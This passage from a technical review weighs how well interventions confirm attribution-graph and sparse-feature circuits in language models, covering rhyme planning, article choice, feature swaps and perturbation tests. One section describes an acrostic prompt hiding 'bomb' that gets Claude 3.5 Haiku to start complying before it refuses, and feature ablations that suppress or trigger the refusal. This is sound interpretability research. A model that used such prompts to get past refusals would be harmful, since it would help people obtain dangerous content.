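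To see how often such steering works, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem received each word once, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because two injections in the same poem are not independent. The scoring is also slightly unclear, because one of the "rabbit" lines given as an example of success ends in "hare".

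The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan injected at the line break, not how often it forms one by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they could not tell whether the model had no plan in the rest or the transcoder had no feature for it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) makes the same claim without using a replacement model. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed vector close to the original. The researchers applied this method to the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, and the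 description at the line break again suggested an ending in "rabbit".

They then rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into vectors, took the difference $\Delta$, and added it to the residual stream $h$ at the line break only:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the added vector relative to the size of $h$. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, with about equal frequency. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Even after "rabbit" was gone, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some of the output was odd, for example "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

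The researchers acknowledge the simpler explanation that the vector just promotes the word "mouse", since that word was in the edited description. Šekrst and Geld raise a more general problem with the method. A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without being a true account of what the activation does. This is a good reason to give the steering result more weight than the description, which also mentioned lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

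The most useful result for the original claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a stricter test in the appendix, which replaces the direction of the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The Haiku result is close to an independent replication, because it used the same model and text position but no transcoder features. Steering at the end of the previous line also changes rhymes in several open models. It is unclear why the stricter test failed on Opus 4.6. The model's plan may matter more at a different layer or be spread over several tokens.

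### A refusal that did not appear

When a user asks which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku says it doesn't know of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever the model is talking to a user. Features for unknown names strengthen them. With a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

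Interventions supported much of this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt should have pushed the model towards a refusal, but it was not enough to cause one.

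This does not strictly refute the circuit, because the "known answer" features were presumably still active in the Jordan prompt and still suppressing the "can't answer" features. A diagram with one arrow that pushes a feature up and another that pushes it down does not show which effect is stronger. To predict the outcome, the researchers would have needed a numerical prediction from the edge weights and a threshold at which the model starts to refuse.

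The researchers had no precise prediction for this intervention, so its failure does not refute the diagram. The result surprised them, which means that their reading of the diagram was wrong or incomplete. The lack of precise predictions also makes the successful interventions weaker evidence for the diagram. Interesting effects required quite high intervention strengths compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

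### What frozen attention hid

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to features on the letter B in the list of options. As in the "Aunt Sally" example, it does not show why the model attended to that option rather than the other two.

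An intervention with frozen attention would not have exposed the problem. Suppressing the features on the letter B would presumably have made "B" less likely, as the graph predicts, even though the graph omits how the model chose that answer. To get further, the researchers had to look beyond the graph. They found three features that seemed to fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features played a crucial role. They guessed that the final token attends to whichever option has such a feature active, but they had no way to trace this.

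In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a way to do so. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a query, computed from the residual stream $x_q$ at the current position, with a key, computed from the residual stream $x_k$ at the earlier one. The score is a product of the two, with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ in between. If sparse autoencoders express each residual stream as a sum of features, with activations $a$ and directions $d$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

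$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, a_j \, d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Sorting these terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. The method explains the score for each position separately, so it doesn't directly explain why the head attended to one position over the others.

For the multiple-choice question, the results largely confirmed the earlier guess. The relevant heads generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers then lowered these features on option B, and in some runs also added them to option A or option C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. How the model recognizes 1945 as correct is still unknown, because error nodes obscure the inputs from the question.

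The method also supported an earlier hypothesis about how the model produces opposites. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (large) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Lindsey and colleagues had found that features for "small" led to features for "large". They suspected that this step depended on attention but could not trace it. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of attention heads performs this step. When they suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries of those heads, the model began to answer with synonyms of "petit".

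The researchers had guessed that the model would answer a question about a banana's color by working out what color a banana is and comparing it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. They found that the attention heads that respond to the stated color come in two sets, one for colors that fit and one for colors that don't. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18+5=23. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse, perhaps because several checks have to succeed before the model answers "Yes".

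Freezing attention can reverse the result of an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku spells out the word, begins to comply with the request, and then breaks off with a sentence that starts with "However". In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promote "However". Ablating these features with attention frozen mostly removed "However", and the model refused directly instead. When attention was free to change, the same ablation made the model continue to comply.

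The experiment with frozen attention suggests that the "new sentence" features affect only the wording of the refusal, while the one with free attention suggests that the refusal depends on them. The free-attention experiment describes how the network would really behave without these features. The graph passed the frozen-attention experiment, which is a fairer test of it.

The same case study includes a comparison intervention, which is rare in these papers. The researchers suspected that the model failed to refuse earlier because it had not yet connected the word it had just spelled with the request to make the thing. They activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times its activation later in the response. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately, though only when attention was not frozen. Activating features for bombs in general,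 over a range of strengths, never made refusal the most likely outcome and raised its probability to 6% at most. This makes it less likely that just any strong push towards the topic of bombs would have caused the refusal.

### What success rate the case studies support

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model is doing. To limit the bias, they tried to run interventions only after settling on a case, so that a failed intervention was less likely to remove the case from the paper. One published intervention failed to produce the expected refusal, which suggests that this worked at least to some extent.

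The quarter is the share of prompts on which the researchers felt they had learned something from the graph. It measures how useful the graphs were, not how often the interventions succeeded. Suppose they had tried 100 prompts, found 25 of the graphs satisfying, and confirmed all 25. The method would then explain at most 25% of the prompts, but anywhere from 25% to 100% of the graphs could be accurate, because a graph can be accurate and still be too confusing to learn from.

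The tests were also lenient. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation as "very coarse", for three reasons. They usually perturbed whole supernodes, and a supernode of six features can have the predicted effect even if two of them do nothing. They mainly checked the direction of each effect, so a fall of 5% and a fall of 80% would both count as matching the graph. And they typically reported only the best of several layer ranges.

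Choosing the layer range that gives the best result can matter a lot. If suppressing a supernode with no real influence moved the answer's logit up or down at random, and the effects at ten different layers were independent, the chance that at least one went in the predicted direction would be over 99.9%. The ranges actually overlap and have similar effects, so the true inflation must be much smaller, but a reader who sees only the best result can't tell how much smaller. The problem is less severe for the effects on other supernodes. In the acronym study, the researchers chose the range that most reduced the answer's logit, so they did not directly maximize the changes in "say DA_" and the other supernodes.

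Even without these problems, the case studies don't include enough information to calculate a confirmation rate. The papers describe the results as "largely consistent" with the graph, or say that they confirm its "major effects", but don't report how many predictions the researchers tested or how many failed. The rhyme injections come closest to giving such a rate, since they cover a random sample of poems and have a clear criterion for success. But the 70% figure is how often steering succeeded for two words in one model, not how often the graphs were accurate.

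The studies support existence claims. On at least one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses something like a representation of Texas to name a capital, and on at least one couplet, it selects a rhyme before it starts the line. A biased sample matters little for these claims because one good example is enough. Shi and colleagues would place the claims fairly high on their scale of evidence because they are based on interventions and measured changes in behavior.

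The studies can't be used to estimate how likely a newly traced graph is to be right. That would require a sample of prompts chosen before anyone had seen their graphs, fixed intervention layers and strengths, and a count of every prediction. Ameisen and colleagues describe a stricter ideal, which is to predict accurately how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

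## Tests repeated over many prompts in open models

Researchers tested feature circuits on whole sets of prompts before attribution graphs existed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues looked for the SAE features behind subject-verb agreement, such as the choice of a plural verb after a plural noun. They ablated everything outside a circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. They also ablated features inside the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. Fairly small circuits recovered most of the preference, but only when they included the SAEs' error terms. Removing the residual-stream errors damaged the model severely, while removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less harm, so some of the computation evidently ran through what the SAE features had missed.

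### The replications gathered on Neuronpedia

After Anthropic published its two papers in March 2025, several groups built their own versions of the method. The research group EleutherAI released a library separate from circuit-tracer, which covers small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The company Goodfire traced how GPT-2 compares numbers, a task whose mechanism earlier work had already described. According to the review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced, these replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though they had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. The behaviours were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the models were much smaller.

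The word "many" doesn't specify a success rate. The Dallas circuit has the most direct support, because Hanna and colleagues tested it by swapping one U.S. state for another in Gemma-2 2B. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* also demonstrates negative steering on two steps of this circuit, using controls in the website's graph viewer. Each of these tests covers a single prompt.

The clearest discrepancy is in how models add numbers. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task do not seem to recover this structure and instead contain lookup table features like those in the Haiku study. According to the review, transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure because their training rewards preserving information rather than geometry.

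Intervening on a lookup feature would not easily settle which account is right. If the network uses a helix, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" may stand for one small region of it, and suppressing that region would still make the answer wrong. The lookup account could therefore pass this test on every prompt without describing the general algorithm. The review also reports that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

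### Planning one word ahead

The most thorough repeated test concerns planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. They say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of some word or concept that meets two conditions:

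1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to produce a context that suits the word.

Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model can predict "is" without representing Austin.

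Both conditions are about causes because earlier studies often relied on probes, small classifiers that predict a model's later words from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen checked one such result. They asked models to continue a story with a new animal character, and in at least some models a probe could often predict the animal in advance. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, so the information the probe used was mostly not controlling the choice.

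The main test uses the choice between "a" and "an". A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should answer "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". The dataset has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an".

All five models got "a" right more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always answered "a", and only the 14B model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, with the 4B and 8B models in between. In a second task, with 360 examples, the models had to say how many animals remain after some have left. Small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb, which suggests that their errors were not simply due to a lack of knowledge.

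In a typical graph for the 14B model, accountant features activate features for saying "a" or "an", and these promote "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen first picked planning features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt. It also had to either promote the planned word (or its start) directly or have that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. This rule leaves researchers much less freedom than grouping features by hand.

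The researchers then set the planning features to zero on prompts a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts it had answered incorrectly. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

Splitting the prompts this way makes some change in the predicted direction likely by chance, because a disturbance can easily spoil a correct answer and will sometimes fix a wrong one. The results therefore need to be compared with those for random features. For each prompt, the researchers intervened on an equal number of randomly chosen active features. Ablating these occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not improve the answers, so the boosting result is stronger evidence than the ablation result.

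Neither intervention had much effect on examples where the answer was "a", which make up 77% of the dataset. The planning account therefore explains the exceptions to a default of "a". This default is reasonable because "a" is far more common than "an" in English, but it means an active planning feature in a graph doesn't show that the feature matters to the answer.

### Is the intermediate step real?

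An accountant feature could also promote "an" directly, if its decoder direction happened to point towards that word. The simple ablation would then still succeed, even though the intermediate "say a/an" features would be unnecessary. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Freezing the intermediate features shows whether the effect passes through them.

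The effects became much weaker. Ablation did less harm, and boosting reduced the probability of the correct article as often as it increased it. Most of the original effect therefore depended on later parts of the network. The freezing also blocked other indirect routes, so the labelled "say a/an" features may not carry all of that effect.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so choosing "an" is just starting to say it. The researchers answer with the counting task, where the planned number "1" leads the model to write "is", because "is 1" is much less plausible as a single unit. Interventions on planning features also worked in this task, but again only for the less common answer, "is".

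The same approach failed in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before one of 411 nouns. Interventions had little effect in any model. The main reason seems to be that few planning features were active. Even the best model got "la" right no more than 60% of the time, so the models may have done little planning.

The results were better in Chinese. A Chinese noun needs a particular measure word after a number, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The researchers wrote ten sentences that needed different measure words, and replaced the planning features of each sentence with those of each of the others. The share of replacements that produced the expected measure word rose with model size, from about 20% to 52.2%. The effects were about half as large when the researchers allowed only direct effects. "Say this measure word" features were often missing from the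 graphs, so some of the indirect effect may pass through computations that the transcoders did not capture.

The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features on the "an" prompts they failed than on those they got right. The smallest models seldom had any, and the 14B model had many whether it passed or failed. Mid-sized models thus often fail because they don't activate the plan strongly enough, which fits the finding that boosting helps.

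### Choosing a rhyme without preparing for it

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had each model write the second line. The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. They then traced up to 100 successfully rhymed couplets for each model.

The graphs for the larger models suggest the following mechanism. Features for a rhyming sound are active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, "near end of line" features cause attention heads to attend to that earlier position and copy the sound forward. The model then outputs a word with that sound.

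Several interventions support this account. Reversing the "end of line" features at the end of the first line, at five times their original strength, reduced rhyming from 100% to below 20% in every model except the smallest. Reversing the "near end of line" features in the second line had a similar effect. The lines remained fluent, so general damage to the models is a less likely explanation. Boosting the "near end of line" features made models rhyme more than two words early.

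The researchers also tested the attention step separately, which a test with frozen attention patterns could not have done. They found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when the "near end of line" features were suppressed, and redirected only this attention to the first token of the prompt. Rhyming accuracy fell well below 100% but stayed 20–30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features themselves. These heads therefore seem to carry only part of the effect.

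To change the rhyme, the researchers multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines rhymed with the other couplet, which meets the condition for forward planning. That rate is fairly good for models that rhyme only about 60% of the time without steering, although the researchers chose both multipliers by manual search.

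Backward planning is harder to measure, since a line can change without becoming a better setup for its last word. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, and steered the model towards the new rhyme on each. If the steered line had set up that rhyme better, the model should have produced it more often there than on the original line, but it did so about equally often on both.

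The researchers also let the model finish the steered line without steering. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% on the original line. The score on the original line was bound to be near 100%, because the researchers had selected only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original line suited the original rhyme better.

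In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed the middle of the line more than ordinary random sampling did. Such a change is necessary for backward planning, but the Qwen results show that it isn't sufficient. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" led to wording that suited "habit", which is more persuasive than a mere change, though nobody has published the same test for Haiku over many couplets. The Qwen results contradict the idea that any model able to rhyme plans its lines this way, but not the finding in Haiku, which is a much more capable model.

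There were some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few couplet graphs contained features for saying a particular word, such as "night", before the model reached it. The researchers steered with such features on openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They checked whether the word appeared, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to it. One successful output was "had a recurring dream". Larger models more often produced the word and adapted the context to it, but no model met all three criteria in more than about 10% of cases.

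### Swapping countries, words and verbs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, published the most detailed success rates. They used Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of 16,384 features at each layer. They built simpler graphs than attribution graphs by connecting features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a component. They then chose components by hand to represent concepts such as China and relations such as "capital city of".

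An intervention ablated the component for something in the prompt and amplified the component for something else. It succeeded if the model gave the answer that fitted the replacement. Asked for China's language with the Nigeria component swapped in, for example, the model should answer "English". The researchers tried almost every possible swap, so the number of trials follows from the design:

| What they swapped | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
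| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | 96% of 270 | 75% of 330 | 48% of 280 |
| Relation | 93% of 60 | 98% of 66 | 23% of 160 |
| Both | 90% of 540 | 64% of 660 | 19% of 1,120 |

The high rates are impressive, especially for swapping both at once, because damage alone would rarely produce the right new answer. The prompts were also worded differently from those the researchers had used to find the components. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%.

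Some choices make the rates look better than they would on new data. Deng and colleagues report results at the best of about 20 steering strengths for each task, and at twice the best strength, the 96% falls to 54%. They also extended the lists of acceptable answers after finding correct answers that their scoring had missed. A few trials could succeed even if the intervention had no effect. France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, so swapping one for another in a question about currency leaves the right answer unchanged. The same is true of the language question for Nigeria, the UK and the US. These are 12 of the 270 trials, too few to change the conclusion.

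The failures differed by task. For country facts, most wrong answers fit the new relation but belonged to the wrong country, often the one in the prompt. For translation, most were other words in the correct language. When the researchers replaced "fish" with another word, the model often answered with a word related to water, such as "sea" or "river". The ablation had apparently left some of the model's associations with fish in place.

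For verbs, swapping the relation usually produced irrelevant or unintelligible text. The success rate was 0% for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense, compared with 81% for giving a verb's first letter. Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the zeros, because the scoring was generous (it accepted "destination" as a synonym for "sink"). A badly chosen strength is also unlikely to explain them, because when the researchers tuned the strength for each relation separately, synonyms and antonyms stayed at 0% and the past tense reached only 3.1%. The researchers suggest that attention heads handle these relations. Ablating the verb components also reduced accuracy on unrelated country questions to 73%, which suggests that these components were not specific to verbs.

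This method tests whether groups of features control the answer, but not whether one feature affects another as an edge in a replacement model's graph predicts. It also replaces the model's activations at each layer with the SAE's output, so it removes the reconstruction errors too. Because these SAEs describe the whole residual stream, an intervention can overwrite information from attention as well as from MLPs.

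Deng and colleagues also tried the method with transcoders, which allow a more relevant comparison. They found language components that affected the output for only seven of the eleven words. Their success rate for changing the language was about 27%, compared with 98% with SAEs. On some prompts, they could ablate essentially all of the most active features without changing the answer, which they attribute partly to information in the error term. The two versions also differ in other ways, including how the researchers built the components, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much worse transcoders are. Still, success rates from SAE steering can't be assumed to apply to transcoder circuits.

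### Corrections and image swaps without a success rate

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to find mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders, made a graph for each reasoning step, and trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features. On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a wrong step a higher error score than a correct one about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. This tests repeatedly whether graphs contain useful information, but it involves no interventions.

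The researchers then intervened on individual examples. For the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the error to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set the feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying an underactive feature. They do not report how often such corrections work across the errors in their dataset.

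As with a late "say Austin" feature, suppressing a last-layer feature that promotes "multiply" should make the model less likely to start that step, whatever caused the mistake. The correction shows that the feature contributed to the wrong output, but it gives little evidence about why the model got the order wrong. Zhao and colleagues also state that, after the swap, they performed all their analysis on the replacement model. If this includes the corrections, those corrections did not test the original network.

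The same problem is explicit in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), in which Yang, Xiong and colleagues trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They traced its response to "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars or Earth. In the Mars case, they suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features they had found in the Earth circuit. The later features and the output changed to Earth.

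Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the changes by inspection. The results show that the replacement model's features work together in a sensible way, but they can't show that the original Gemma uses the same circuit. The paper's statement that its interventions prove the circuits to be causal is therefore too strong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of human work makes quantitative evaluation difficult, but they could still have applied the same interventions to the original Gemma and compared the results.

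### Designs and outcomes

In the table below, "confirmed" means the predicted effect appeared in most trials or clearly exceeded a control. "Partly confirmed" means it appeared in a minority of trials. All Qwen-3 results use per-layer transcoders.

| Outcome | Claim | Study and model | Prompts or trials | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | Country components determine which country an answer is about | Deng and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B with SAEs | 270 | 96% |
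| Confirmed | Language components determine the language of a translation | Same | 66 | 98% |
| Confirmed | Planning features promote "an" | Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 4B–14B | 105 "an" prompts, split by whether the model was right | Boosting helped, and boosting random features did not |
| Confirmed | Line-ending features are needed for rhyming | Same study, Qwen-3 1.7B–14B | Up to 100 couplets per model | Rhyming fell from 100% to below 20% |
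| Partly confirmed | Rhyme features choose the rhyme | Same study, Qwen-3 8B–14B | Up to 100 couplets per model | About 40% |
| Partly confirmed | Planned nouns determine Chinese measure words | Same study, Qwen-3 0.6B–14B | All pairings of 10 sentences | About 20% to 52%, rising with size |
| Partly confirmed | Features for a coming word adapt the text before it | Same study, Qwen-3 0.6B–14B | 100 story openings | At most about 10% met all three criteria |
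| Partly confirmed | Language components made of transcoder features determine the language | Deng and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Seven words, number of trials not published | About 27% |
| Contradicted | Planning features determine "a" | Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 0.6B–14B | 353 "a" prompts | Almost no effect |
| Contradicted | Planning features determine "el" or "la" | Same | 411 | Little effect, with few such features active |
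| Contradicted | Rhyme features make the line suit the new rhyme | Same | Up to 100 couplets per model | No clear improvement |
| Contradicted | Components determine synonym, antonym and past-tense answers | Deng and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B with SAEs | 96 | 0% |
| No denominator | Small open models reproduce the findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replications in the review by Lindsey and colleagues, several models | Not published | "Many" reproduced |
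| No denominator | Changing one feature corrects a reasoning error | Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders | Two examples, number of attempts not published | Both corrected |
| No denominator | Swapping visual features changes Mars to Earth | Yang and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B with transcoders in place of MLPs | One example, number of attempts not published | Output changed, but only in the replacement model |

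## Systematic comparison of predicted and measured perturbation effects

Nearly every test so far began with an interesting claim, such as a planned rhyme or a step through Texas, and perturbed the features involved. A stricter test is to perturb every feature in a graph and compare each effect with the graph's prediction. Few researchers have tried this. Ameisen and colleagues did so on a small scale in an appendix, and their results are probably still the best evidence of how accurate attribution graphs are in general.

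### Influence as a sum over paths

An edge in the graph gives only a direct effect. To predict what happens when a feature disappears, we have to add up every route by which it acts, including routes through other features. Ameisen and colleagues start from the same rescaled absolute edge weights as the replacement score. Let $P$ be the matrix of these weights, where $P_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all the paths between them:

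$$R = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers paths with one edge, the second paths with two, and so on. To calculate a feature's influence on the output, the researchers average its influence on the possible next tokens in the graph, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

Suppose that each feature's activation in the earlier invented chain A → B → C equals its total input. A supplies 2 of B's 5 units, and B supplies 7.5 of C's 9, so the influence of A on C is 2/5 × 7.5/9, or one third. If the chain is real, ablating A lowers C from 9 to 6, which is also a drop of one third. So when every edge is positive and no feature falls to its threshold, the influence score is the fraction of the target's activation that ablating the source should remove.

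Negative edges break this match. Suppose A also excites a feature D, which inhibits C. D has an activation of 3, of which A supplies 2, and the edge from D to C is −4.5. Other sources add 6, so C is still at 9. Ablating A now lowers C by 3 through B and raises it by 3 through D, so C doesn't change at all. But the score ignores signs. C's inputs add up to 18 in absolute value, and the influence of A on C is

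$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{7.5}{18} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{4.5}{18} = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

This is the same score as before, although the predicted effect is now zero.

### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues ran two tests of the influence score, each on a sample of 20 prompts. In the first, they ablated each feature, using constrained patching over different ranges of layers, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation. They then compared how well the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence on the output predicted this change. Influence predicted it best, followed by direct edges and then activation. This is some support for the longer paths in the graph, which influence includes but direct edges don't.

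The researchers correlated the logarithms of these quantities. Logarithms suit the KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. But the KL divergence is never negative and doesn't show which tokens became more or less likely, so a feature could influence the output by the predicted amount while pushing it towards the wrong token.

In the second test, they ablated every feature in each graph and recorded how much the later features changed relative to their original activations. The patching range covered the source feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary. The Spearman correlation between influence and measured change was 0.72, averaged over the prompts. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence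 but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

The two rankings would have had little in common if the network had usually compensated for an ablation by activating previously inactive features, or had relied mainly on mechanisms missing from the graphs.

### What a correlation of 0.72 leaves open

The Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it doesn't depend on the absolute size of the effects. If every measured effect were a tenth of the predicted one, the correlation would still be 1. The rankings themselves agree only partly, since a correlation of 0.72 means that influence accounts for about half of the variance in the ranks (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

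The test also ignores direction. Because influence is unsigned, the researchers took the absolute value of each measured change. If ablating one feature was predicted to lower another by 30% but raised it by 30%, the pair would count as agreement. The case studies mostly checked the direction of an effect and ignored its size, so neither kind of test checks the signed amounts that the edges predict.

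Third, some of the direct effects are nearly forced. With a patching range of three layers, any target that reads the residual stream up to three layers after the source comes directly after MLP outputs that the experiment holds fixed. If features were spread evenly over 17 layers (the number of MLP layers in the 18-layer research model), about a third of all pairs in different layers would be this close together. For these pairs, the experiment can measure only direct effects, which the transcoder's own weights determine.

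Even so, 0.72 may not be too high. The influence score for a nearby pair also includes paths through intermediate features, which constrained patching blocks. The forced effects should raise the correlation and the blocked paths should lower it. We can't tell which matters more, because Ameisen and colleagues don't report the correlation separately for near and distant targets. A value for targets more than three layers away would be much more informative, since most of the risk lies there.

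They also report no baseline for this test, although they had two for the first one. A simple rule, such as ranking pairs by the source's activation or by the distance between layers, would presumably produce some positive correlation. So would a transcoder with random directions, at least for nearby pairs. Without these baselines, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.72 comes from what the transcoder has learned.

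A later test with a different kind of feature kept the signs of the effects. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes graphs that connect SAE features in one turn of a conversation to those in another. The researchers added a unit vector along the source feature's decoder direction at every token of its turn, then compared the change in the target's input with the edge weight. On 300 held-out conversations, they found substantial agreement in both the ranking and the proportional size of the effects. These edges are first-order approximations, which assume that effects grow in proportion to the perturbation, and the test mainly shows that this assumption is reasonable for small perturbations. It does not show whether a transcoder computes its answer in the same way as the MLP it replaces.

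### Giving both models the same push

Ameisen and colleagues hold that a replacement model should respond to a perturbation as the original network does. This is a higher standard than matching outputs, which Šekrst and Geld write is how researchers judge whether a CLT is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by perturbing the original network and the local replacement model at a single token position and comparing the changes at each later layer.

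Since the two models agree exactly without a perturbation, any disagreement comes from how they respond. The researchers froze attention in both models, but they let the replacement model activate features that had been inactive. They used three kinds of perturbation:

- They changed a feature in an earlier layer. They consider this the most realistic kind.
- They added a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream, which is the direction to which the replacement model is most sensitive.
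- They added a random direction, which may have little effect on either model.

Let $\delta$ be the change in the original's activations at some later layer, and $\hat{\delta}$ the change in the replacement model's. The cosine similarity between them measures whether the two changes point the same way. The normalized squared error also depends on their sizes, and in its usual form it is

$$E = \frac{\|\hat{\delta} - \delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

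One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the cosine similarity ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation.

The two averages are easier to interpret together. If the cosine similarity is $c$ and the replacement model's change is $r$ times as long as the original's, then

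$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$, the smallest possible error is 0.36, and two changes of equal length give exactly 0.4. So one layer later, the replacement model seems to get the size of the response about right, and nearly all the error comes from its direction. This is a rough inference from two averages, but it suggests that the models start out in reasonable agreement. (If the compared activations include the residual stream, some of this agreement is automatic, because the injected vector remains in both models.)

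The agreement then gets worse with each layer. The direction of the predicted response gets worse gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. For example, when the cosine similarity has fallen to 0.5, a predicted response of the correct length has an error of 1, which is no better than predicting no change. A predicted response three times the correct length has an error of 7.

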